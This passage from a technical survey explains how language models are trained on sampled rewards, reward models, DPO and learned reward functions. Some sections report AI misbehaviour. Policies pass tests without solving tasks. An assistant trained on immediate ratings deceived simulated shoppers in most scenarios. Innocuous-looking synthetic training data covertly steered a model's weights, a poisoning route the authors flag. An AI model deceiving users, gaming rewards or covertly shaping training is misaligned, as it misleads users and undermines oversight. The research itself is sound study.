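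*SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise for the same purpose, and *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) trains with *SofT-GRPO*'s objective. *SofT-GRPO* stores the noisy values from each attempt and makes them more probable if the attempt scored better than others on the same problem. *GRADE* uses the noise to backpropagate through a token choice, while *SofT-GRPO* treats it as an action that a score-function method can reinforce.

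## The case for learning from sampled scores

The score-function estimator needs only the scores of finished answers, whether they come from a script that counts matching words, a compiler or a human rater. The same formula applies to tasks in which something else responds to the model between its actions.

Let $\tau$ be a complete episode: the prompt, everything the model wrote, and everything that a search engine, a terminal or a user sent back. If $R(\tau)$ is its score, the gradient of the expected score has the same form as for a single answer:

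$$\nabla_\theta \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big(R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

The log-probability of the episode has three parts:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log d(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of prompts and $P$ describes how the environment responds. Neither depends on the weights, so both derivatives are zero. As Lambert shows, only the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities remain. The estimator doesn't require $P$, so a developer can train an agent on a real search engine without modelling the search engine. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives its training objective in this form, with a sum over the agent's actions.

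### What a baseline does

Take again the three tokens A, B and C with equal logits, where A scores 1 and the others 0. If the program draws token $y$, the estimate for the logit of token $k$ is

$$(r - b)\,(\mathbf{1}[y = k] - p_k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the token drawn and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the baseline. Apart from the factor $(r-b)$, this is the update from pretraining, with the sampled token in place of the correct one.

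Without a baseline, drawing A gives an estimate of 2/3 for A's logit, and drawing B or C gives 0. The mean is 2/9, which is the exact gradient, and the variance is 8/81. With a baseline of 1/3, the average score, drawing A gives 4/9 and drawing B or C gives 1/9. The mean is still 2/9, but the variance falls to 2/81, so a quarter as many samples give the same accuracy. The variances for B's and C's logits stay at 2/81 each, so the total over the three logits falls by half.

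The baseline also lets the policy learn from failures, because drawing B now lowers B's logit and raises the other two. The mean stays the same because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big) = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

This works for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer. It may depend on the prompt or on the current weights.

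### Training on translation and captioning metrics

Researchers were training text generators directly on their evaluation metrics years before RLHF. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used REINFORCE to maximize BLEU and ROUGE-2, which measures how many of a reference summary's two-word sequences appear in the output. They also wanted to remove *exposure bias*, which arises because a network trained only to continue correct text must continue its own text in use, where early mistakes can lead to more. REINFORCE addresses this problem too, because it trains the network on its own output.

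"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" reports that REINFORCE did not converge from random weights in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a random network almost never writes a sentence that earns a useful score. The paper's method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary next-word training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extends it backward a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

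| Task and metric | Next-word training | Differentiable variant | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

The differentiable variant fed the network a weighted mixture of its most probable words. Its loss was still next-word prediction rather than the metric, so the variant was not a fair test of relaxation.

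MIXER improved the metric it trained on but sometimes lowered another. A summarizer trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 after ordinary training and 9.32 after training on BLEU.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed another way to train on metrics without derivatives. Minimum risk training draws a set $S$ of candidate translations and treats it as though it contained every possible translation. Each candidate gets a share

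$$Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha},$$

and training maximizes the average score under these shares. Raising one candidate's share must lower another's, so the candidates compete directly. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 samples per sentence, $\alpha = 0.005$ and a smoothed version of BLEU.

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) used the score of the model's "greedy" caption, which it writes by always picking the most probable word, as the baseline. Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy caption. The baseline requires one extra forward pass and no second network.

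"Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" reports results from training on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to rarer phrases. CIDEr rose from 90.9 to 106.3, slightly above MIXER's 104.9. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which were not used in training, rose by 1.4 to 3.3 points. On the official test server for the MSCOCO image dataset, the best CIDEr score was 114.7, compared with a previous record of 104.9.

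### Does the reward cause the improvement?

A rising score after training does not prove that the model learned from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-English translator using REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

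A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, but individual updates are not zero without a baseline. Each update raises the probability of the sampled token, which was usually already likely. Choshen and colleagues simulated single updates from 10,000 pretrained distributions and found that the ten most likely tokens nearly always gained probability. They called this sharpening the *peakiness effect* and suspected that it explained the better translations.

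They also doubted that REINFORCE could make good tokens likely if the model initially gave them a low probability. In a simulation with 30,715 tokens, the best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps. In the real translation model, the correct token ranked below third in about half of the cases that the model got wrong.

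Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, noticed that the earlier experiment had reused the translation model's training data, so there was little left to learn. They tested translation of TED talk subtitles, starting from a model trained either on the same kind of text or on other text. The scores below are BLEU, and those for reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

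| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU, running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

All the gains were small on familiar text. On new text, the real reward helped considerably, but the constant reward did not help, even though it sharpened the distribution more than any other setting. This is good evidence that sharpening alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference translations reached 29.38 on the new domain, so reinforcement learning makes most sense when scores are available but correct answers are not.

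The results also show that an unbiased estimator is not always the best choice. Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training does not maximize the expected score, because it renormalizes over the sampled set. In their counterexample, it settles at a parameter value of about 0.295 instead of the optimum, 0.25, but this lowers the expected reward only from 0.5625 to about 0.5605. In the translation experiments, minimum risk training did better than unbiased REINFORCE, though it also used five samples per sentence instead of one.

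The objection about unlikely tokens still holds, but in a weaker form. Kiegeland and Kreutzer moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks by sampling at a higher temperature or subtracting a baseline. However, training a model on its own samples cannot reinforce an answer the model never samples.

### Using the other samples as a baseline

PPO, the standard method in early RLHF, gets its baseline from a critic, a network that predicts the eventual reward at every token. Training can then require four networks in memory: the critic, the policy, the reward model and a copy of the starting model. Newer methods remove the critic by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores.

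In *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out* (RLOO), the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

$A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*, the number that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. No answer affects its own baseline, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

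Captioning researchers used the average score of the other samples as a baseline before RLHF researchers did. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) replaced the greedy caption's score with this average and found it faster and more effective. The greedy baseline was also later used for language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, which compares a sampled response with the greedy one.

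*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

For the same four scores, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would be 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying those by 4/3 gives the RLOO values. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, always matches RLOO up to such a factor.

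Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If one question has one correct answer out of 16 and another has eight, the average size of the advantages on the first is 23 percent of that on the second without the division, and 48 percent with it. Lambert describes this as a bias, but notes that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions that the model has just begun to solve.

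GRPO also lets developers take several gradient steps on one batch of answers. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, so the program tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio has moved too far in the desired direction, the token's gradient becomes zero. This clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, affects rare tokens most. If the limit is a ratio of 1.2, a token that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 exceeds it, but one that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 does not.

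Lambert explains that clipping can suppress rare but important reasoning steps, and describes two newer methods that address this. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole answer. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits how strongly the ratio scales each token's gradient but doesn't set the gradient to zero.

### Why a pretrained start makes the variance tolerable

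A pretrained network can have far fewer likely tokens to sample from than a random network with the same vocabulary, which makes its sampling less noisy. The noise at one position can be measured by the average squared size of the factor $(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k)$, summed over the vocabulary, which is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. This is almost 1 for a uniform choice among 10,000 words, and about 0.02 if one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01. Over 100 positions, the noise therefore adds up to about 100 for a random network, but only about 7 for a pretrained one with that 0.99/0.01 split at 90 positions and an even split between two tokens at the other ten.

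Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this concentration of probability makes elaborate variance reduction unnecessary in RLHF. PPO has a setting that trades noise for bias by relying less on the observed reward and more on the critic's predictions. In their tests, the reward fell steadily as PPO relied more on the critic. They also found that PPO's clipping applied less than 5 percent of the time and removing it did no harm.

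The table compares several methods on summarizing Reddit posts and on dialogue, using models with about 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
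| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO had the best result in every column, and even REINFORCE with one sample per prompt beat PPO. But the gap to PPO may be exaggerated. In the Llama dialogue experiment, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check the judge's verdicts against human judgments.

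Pretraining concentrates a model's probability on a few tokens, which reduces noise in the sampled gradients but also limits exploration. Choshen and colleagues worried about this concentration because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token will seldom sample another. Pretraining therefore makes sampled gradients usable, but it also determines which answers they can reinforce.

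### Verifiable rewards

The translation experiments showed that training could raise BLEU, but BLEU is a crude measure of translation quality. Mathematics and programming have metrics closer to the real goal, and the program that computes them can also supply the reward. However, a policy can still learn to pass tests without solving the task.

DeepSeek's report on its R1 models (January 2025) is the best-known demonstration of learning from sampled scores. For R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. Simple rules rewarded correct final answers and the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the average share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

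Developers have since simplified the procedure. Lambert reports that many turn off the KL penalty when they train reasoning models. They also draw many more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group.

The question that Choshen and colleagues raised also applies to these methods. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which favours tokens that are already likely and so strengthened a habit of reasoning in code that happened to help this model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. A gain on one model family is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, and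 a control run with random rewards is a useful check.

### What sampling costs

Training on sampled scores uses a lot of computation for little information. A model that makes 16 attempts at a question, each 10,000 tokens long, writes 160,000 tokens and receives 16 pass-or-fail scores. Each score carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1 percent of the time.

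RLOO and GRPO also give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution contains a wrong step but reaches the right result, training makes the wrong step more probable along with the rest. Over many samples, useful steps should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, but detecting this difference takes more samples as answers get longer. PPO's critic can assign different credit to each token, which helps if its predictions are accurate enough.

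If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ pass-or-fail attempts all get the same score is $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With $K = 16$, this is about 1 in 33,000 at $p = 0.5$, but 85 percent at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. Developers therefore need questions that the model solves some of the time, and they have to change the questions as the model improves.

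### Training for pass@k

Sometimes only one of several attempts needs to succeed, for example when a program can check them all. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with verifiable rewards usually beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models did better when each had many. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and made them lose some of the rarer ones.

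A developer can train on pass@k instead. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta p$ gives hard questions more weight. For $k = 8$, it is 5.6 on a question the model solves 5 percent of the time and 0.06 on one it solves half the time. Training on single attempts gives both questions a factor of 1.

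The leave-one-out idea also works here. A group of $k$ answers scores 1 if any of them is correct, and the credit for answer $i$ is the difference between this score and the score the group would have had without it. The difference is 1 only if answer $i$ is the only correct one. If two answers are correct, neither gets credit, because the group would have succeeded with either one alone. This estimate is unbiased, but it makes the signal even rarer. On the question with a 5 percent success rate, only 28 percent of groups of eight contain exactly one correct answer.

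Walder and Karkhanis (2025) reduce this noise in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* by drawing more than $k$ answers and averaging over all subsets of size $k$. Their method also lets developers start training with a high $k$, which encourages the model to explore, and lower it later to improve single attempts, so they don't have to choose between good results on one attempt and on $k$ attempts.

### Perturbing weights instead of sampling tokens

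It is also possible to add the randomness to the weights. MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), draws a random vector $z$ with one entry per weight. It scores the model twice, once with the weights shifted slightly along $z$ and once with them shifted the opposite way, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{J(\theta + \epsilon z) - J(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z.$$

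One method shifts a model's weights slightly in a random direction $z$ and then in the opposite direction, and moves them toward whichever gives the higher score. It needs no backward pass, and a program can save memory by regenerating $z$ from a random seed instead of storing it. On a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, Malladi and colleagues could train a 30-billion-parameter model this way, compared with a 2.7-billion-parameter model using backpropagation.

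MeZO can directly optimize accuracy or F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, training a 13-billion-parameter model on F1 raised its F1 score from 46.2 to 78.5. But training on the ordinary next-token loss with the same method raised it to 84.7, perhaps because F1 gave a coarser training signal.

A gradient estimate from one random direction is very noisy in a model with billions of weights, because its variance is roughly the squared length of the gradient times the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues argue that pretraining also helps the method work at this scale. After pretraining, the loss on a well-prompted task curves noticeably in relatively few directions, and the number of these directions determines how fast the method learns.

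*Evolution strategies* use a larger set of perturbed models and average their random shifts, weighted by score. This is the score-function estimator applied to a normal distribution over weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big(F(w)\big) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big(F(w)\,(w - \theta)\big),$$

where $F(w)$ is the score of a model with weights $w$. The noise in the weights smooths the objective, so each model can write at temperature zero, as it might in the final evaluation. Longer answers also add no further random choices, which avoids one source of noise in token-based methods.

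In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train all the weights of Qwen and Llama models. They needed only 30 perturbed copies per step, far fewer than earlier work on much smaller networks. Their method did better than PPO and GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports results close to GRPO's on mathematics and reasoning with similar computation, but finds that the models lost much more of their earlier abilities than with GRPO, which changed fewer weights and by smaller amounts.

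## The case for optimizing a stand-in for the evaluation

Learning from sampled scores requires the metric's value for every sampled answer, and a training run can involve millions of answers. A program can check that many, but people can't, and some consequences of an answer only appear days later. Developers therefore often optimize a surrogate that is easier to compute or differentiate, such as a network that predicts human choices, a loss over recorded comparisons, or a simulated outcome. Some recent methods choose the surrogate partly by using the evaluation itself.

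### The reward model

RLHF's surrogate is the reward model, and its loss follows from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score, and that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, the gradient for one comparison is

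$$-\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_r) - r_\phi(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_c) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. The loss is 0.31 and the first factor is 0.27. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31 and the factor 0.73, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it doesn't hurt training.

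A reward model is differentiable, yet RLHF normally uses only its scores. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the discreteness of text. The score-function estimator treats the score as a plain number, and the derivation in *REAL* (2026) assumes that this number does not itself depend on the policy's weights. Developers can therefore replace the reward model with a program, or combine several scorers, without changing the training algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the scorers are language models that read an answer and a question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities they give to the desired reply. Those log-probabilities are smooth functions of the scorers' inputs, but the method still treats the sum as a plain number.

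RLHF often applies the usual KL penalty by subtracting $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ from the reward. This term is an exception to the assumption that the reward does not depend on the policy's weights. Leaving out its derivative causes no bias, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline causes none.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the objective that RLHF already uses, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning:

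$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty is the average of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, so one can combine it with the reward and rewrite the objective as

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

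$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1, and it does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

With three tokens A, B and C that are equally likely under the reference, rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.576 and the others 0.212 each. With $\beta = 0.1$, A gets 0.9999. Real answers are too numerous to add up $Z(x)$, so this formula cannot produce the policy directly. But taking logarithms and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

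$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the first term is 0.547 for A and −0.453 for B. Their difference is 1, the same as the difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

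$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This loss is the reward-model loss with the log-ratio as the score, so developers don't need a separate reward model. They also don't need to sample during training, because the loss averages over recorded pairs instead of the policy's new answers. Its gradient requires only the log-probabilities of fixed texts, which backpropagation can differentiate as easily as in pretraining.

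The DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a larger weight when the policy's log-ratios rank the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short dialogues.

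DPO cannot optimize an arbitrary outside metric because its loss does not take a score as input. A developer who wants programs to pass unit tests can sample several programs and label the better one in each pair as preferred, but these labels record only which program scored higher. A program that passes nine tests is labeled as preferred in the same way whether the other program passes eight or two, and two programs with equal scores provide no pair.

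Labels from a metric also change how the penalty works. If 73 percent of people prefer one answer, the average loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 1. If a metric always ranks the same answer higher, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so $\beta$ no longer sets a finite distance from the reference. The pairs are also fixed, so they may contain nothing like the answers the policy writes later in training.

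According to Lambert and Calandra, DPO reduces the mismatch between the reward model and the policy because it trains both together. This addresses one of the three links they describe. But it makes each harder to study separately, and developers still have to choose the preference data and the evaluation. In principle the trained policy can also serve as a reward model, though they consider this largely untested. If people prefer the wrong answers, DPO will reproduce their mistakes even without a separate reward model.

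### Simulating the consequences of an answer

People often misjudge advice when they have to rate it before they know its results. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot that says a television has the right screen, and discover that this was wrong only after buying the television. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings rewards a model for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what happens next before the advice is rated.

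They tested this with a shopping assistant, played by Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. Each scenario had ten items, each with eight features and a price, and the customer had to ask the assistant about the features. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, who talked to two stores' assistants, decided what to buy, and said which store had served it better. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the item met its requirements before judging the stores. They trained each assistant with both PPO and DPO, using 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

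The final measure was the customer's utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an item without the required feature, and 1 for buying an item with it. If price also mattered, a suitable item instead scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. With PPO and immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero, but with hindsight feedback both rose.

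Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants had a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome. Those who bought an item could then keep or return it, which gave the regret rate.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
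|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought (first column), so immediate ratings are a poor training signal here. The assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in 80 percent of scenarios, and the other in none. But the study used only ten scenarios with replies written in advance, so it provides less evidence about the assistants than one might expect from 200 participants. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because a product either has a feature or lacks it.

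The simulation must not depend on what the assistant said. If the assistant falsely claimed that a television had 8K resolution, a simulator given the conversation could repeat the error. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, and argue that the assistant then has no incentive to manipulate the predicted outcomes. An inaccurate simulator could still distort training, for example by rewarding the assistant for recommending a brand that the simulator consistently overrates.

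This simulator gives the evaluator better information but, unlike the differentiable simulators in robotics, returns no derivatives. The evaluator's choice still influences the policy through a reward model and PPO, or through the DPO loss.

### Learning a reward function from validation scores

A developer can choose the reward function by how well it trains a policy, instead of improving the ratings. This makes training a two-level problem, like training a world model on the return. The inner level trains a policy on a reward function $\phi$, and the outer level adjusts how $\phi$ is chosen so that the policy does well on the evaluation.

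Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train a small language model to write reward functions. Their method, DERL, gives this model a few measurements and lets it combine them by arithmetic. For the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, $g_1$ is 1 if the task succeeds, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the average scores of the steps in the first, middle and last thirds of the attempt. One formula it produced was

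$$g_1 + \frac{g_2\,g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}.$$

At each outer step, the generator writes eight formulas, and GRPO trains a separate policy on each. The researchers measure each policy's success rate $v(\phi)$ on validation tasks and use it as the reward for the formula. If $\psi$ stands for the generator's weights, the outer gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \pi_\psi}\big(v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi)\big).$$

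This method also uses the score-function estimator, but each sample is a whole training run instead of one answer. An earlier version, titled *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, described the method as "differentiable in meta-optimization". The current version explains that the method does not differentiate the validation score with respect to the formula or the policy, so the outer metric can be anything that returns a number.

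The table gives success rates on task types the policy did not see in training, and exact match on MATH for a model trained only on MATH. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps.

| Reward (results in %) | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, new task types | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 29.7 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Average of all measurements | 30.5 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
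| RLVMR | 56.3 | 26.5 | – |
| DERL, one formula | 65.0 | 30.1 | 60.5 |
| DERL, new formula each round | 76.4 | 31.3 | 60.9 |

Training on another reward can lead to more success than training on success itself. With unlimited training, a reward for success should be hard to beat. But real training stops early, and a single 1 or 0 at the end of a long attempt gives the policy little to learn from. The analysis in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) allows for this by evaluating the policy that a finite training run returns. A different reward can improve that policy even if it wouldn't change the result of perfect optimization. On MATH, where success is already a reliable signal and training on it works well, DERL gained less than two points.

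The search takes a lot of compute. DERL used 40 to 128 inner training runs when it kept one formula for the whole of training, while the methods it was compared with did no search. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on GSM8K that gave other ways of proposing formulas the same number of inner runs. The final policy scored 79.2 percent with DERL, 77.2 with GPT-4o proposing formulas from earlier results, 76.5 with random search, and 75.8 with the plain success reward. Updating the generator seems to help, though the gain over GPT-4o is only two points. Using four formulas per step instead of eight halved the compute for the search and gave almost the same result.

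In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 at the first outer step to 0.87 at the fourth, mostly because the generator stopped writing formulas that crashed or penalized success. The best score hardly changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. At the fourth step the generator wrote the same formula three times, and the resulting policies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. The eight formulas at that step covered a wider range, from 0.824 to 0.898, so some of the differences between them may be real. But a single validation score separates failing formulas from working ones more clearly than it ranks the working ones.

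### Scoring training data with higher-order gradients

DERL gets one number from each inner training run. If the outer metric is differentiable, backpropagation through the run can provide a separate number for every training example. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) use these per-example numbers to train a generator of synthetic texts. They want a second model, the target model, to do well on a metric $\Phi$ after ordinary training on those texts.

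Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, multiplies the target model's loss on text $i$ by a weight $w_i$. All the weights equal 1 during training, so they have no effect on the result, but one can still ask how the metric would change if a weight changed slightly:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}.$$

A positive $\tau_i$ means that training a little more on text $i$ would improve the metric. For a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule gives

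$$\tau_i = -\eta\,\nabla\Phi(\theta') \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on text $i$, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the target model's weights before and after the step. A text gets a high score if the update it causes points in the direction that improves the metric.

Suppose a model has one weight, now at 0, and the metric is $-(\theta - 1)^2$. Two examples have loss gradients of −2 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. A gradient step on both examples moves the weight to 0.1, where the metric's derivative is 1.8, so the examples' scores are 0.36 and −0.18. The first example moves the weight towards 1, where the metric is highest, and the second moves it away.

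When the target model trains for several steps, the backward pass must go through all the updates. Each update already contains a gradient, so this requires higher-order gradients. The method then uses the scores $\tau_i$ as ordinary rewards to train the generator with GRPO. It therefore differentiates through the target model's training but treats the texts as samples.

Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets to test how precise this control could be. In one experiment, a Llama 3.2 model paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 trained on the paraphrases. The metric rewarded changes in a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's output weights whose signs formed a QR code. Each of the 200 generator updates used 98,304 paraphrases. At the end, ordinary training on the generator's texts produced a code that a phone could scan. They ran the experiment once, without a separate test on new articles.

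A smaller experiment encoded the number 67 in a six-by-seven patch of weights, and its paraphrases still looked normal to a reader. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same method to hide harmful effects in training data.

In two other experiments, the result was visible in the generator's output. When the metric was the target model's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to paraphrase the English articles in that language, though no prompt mentioned translation. When the metric was the loss on an arbitrary string of 32 characters, the generator learned to write that string. Using the metric itself as the reward, without the per-text scores, failed in both experiments.

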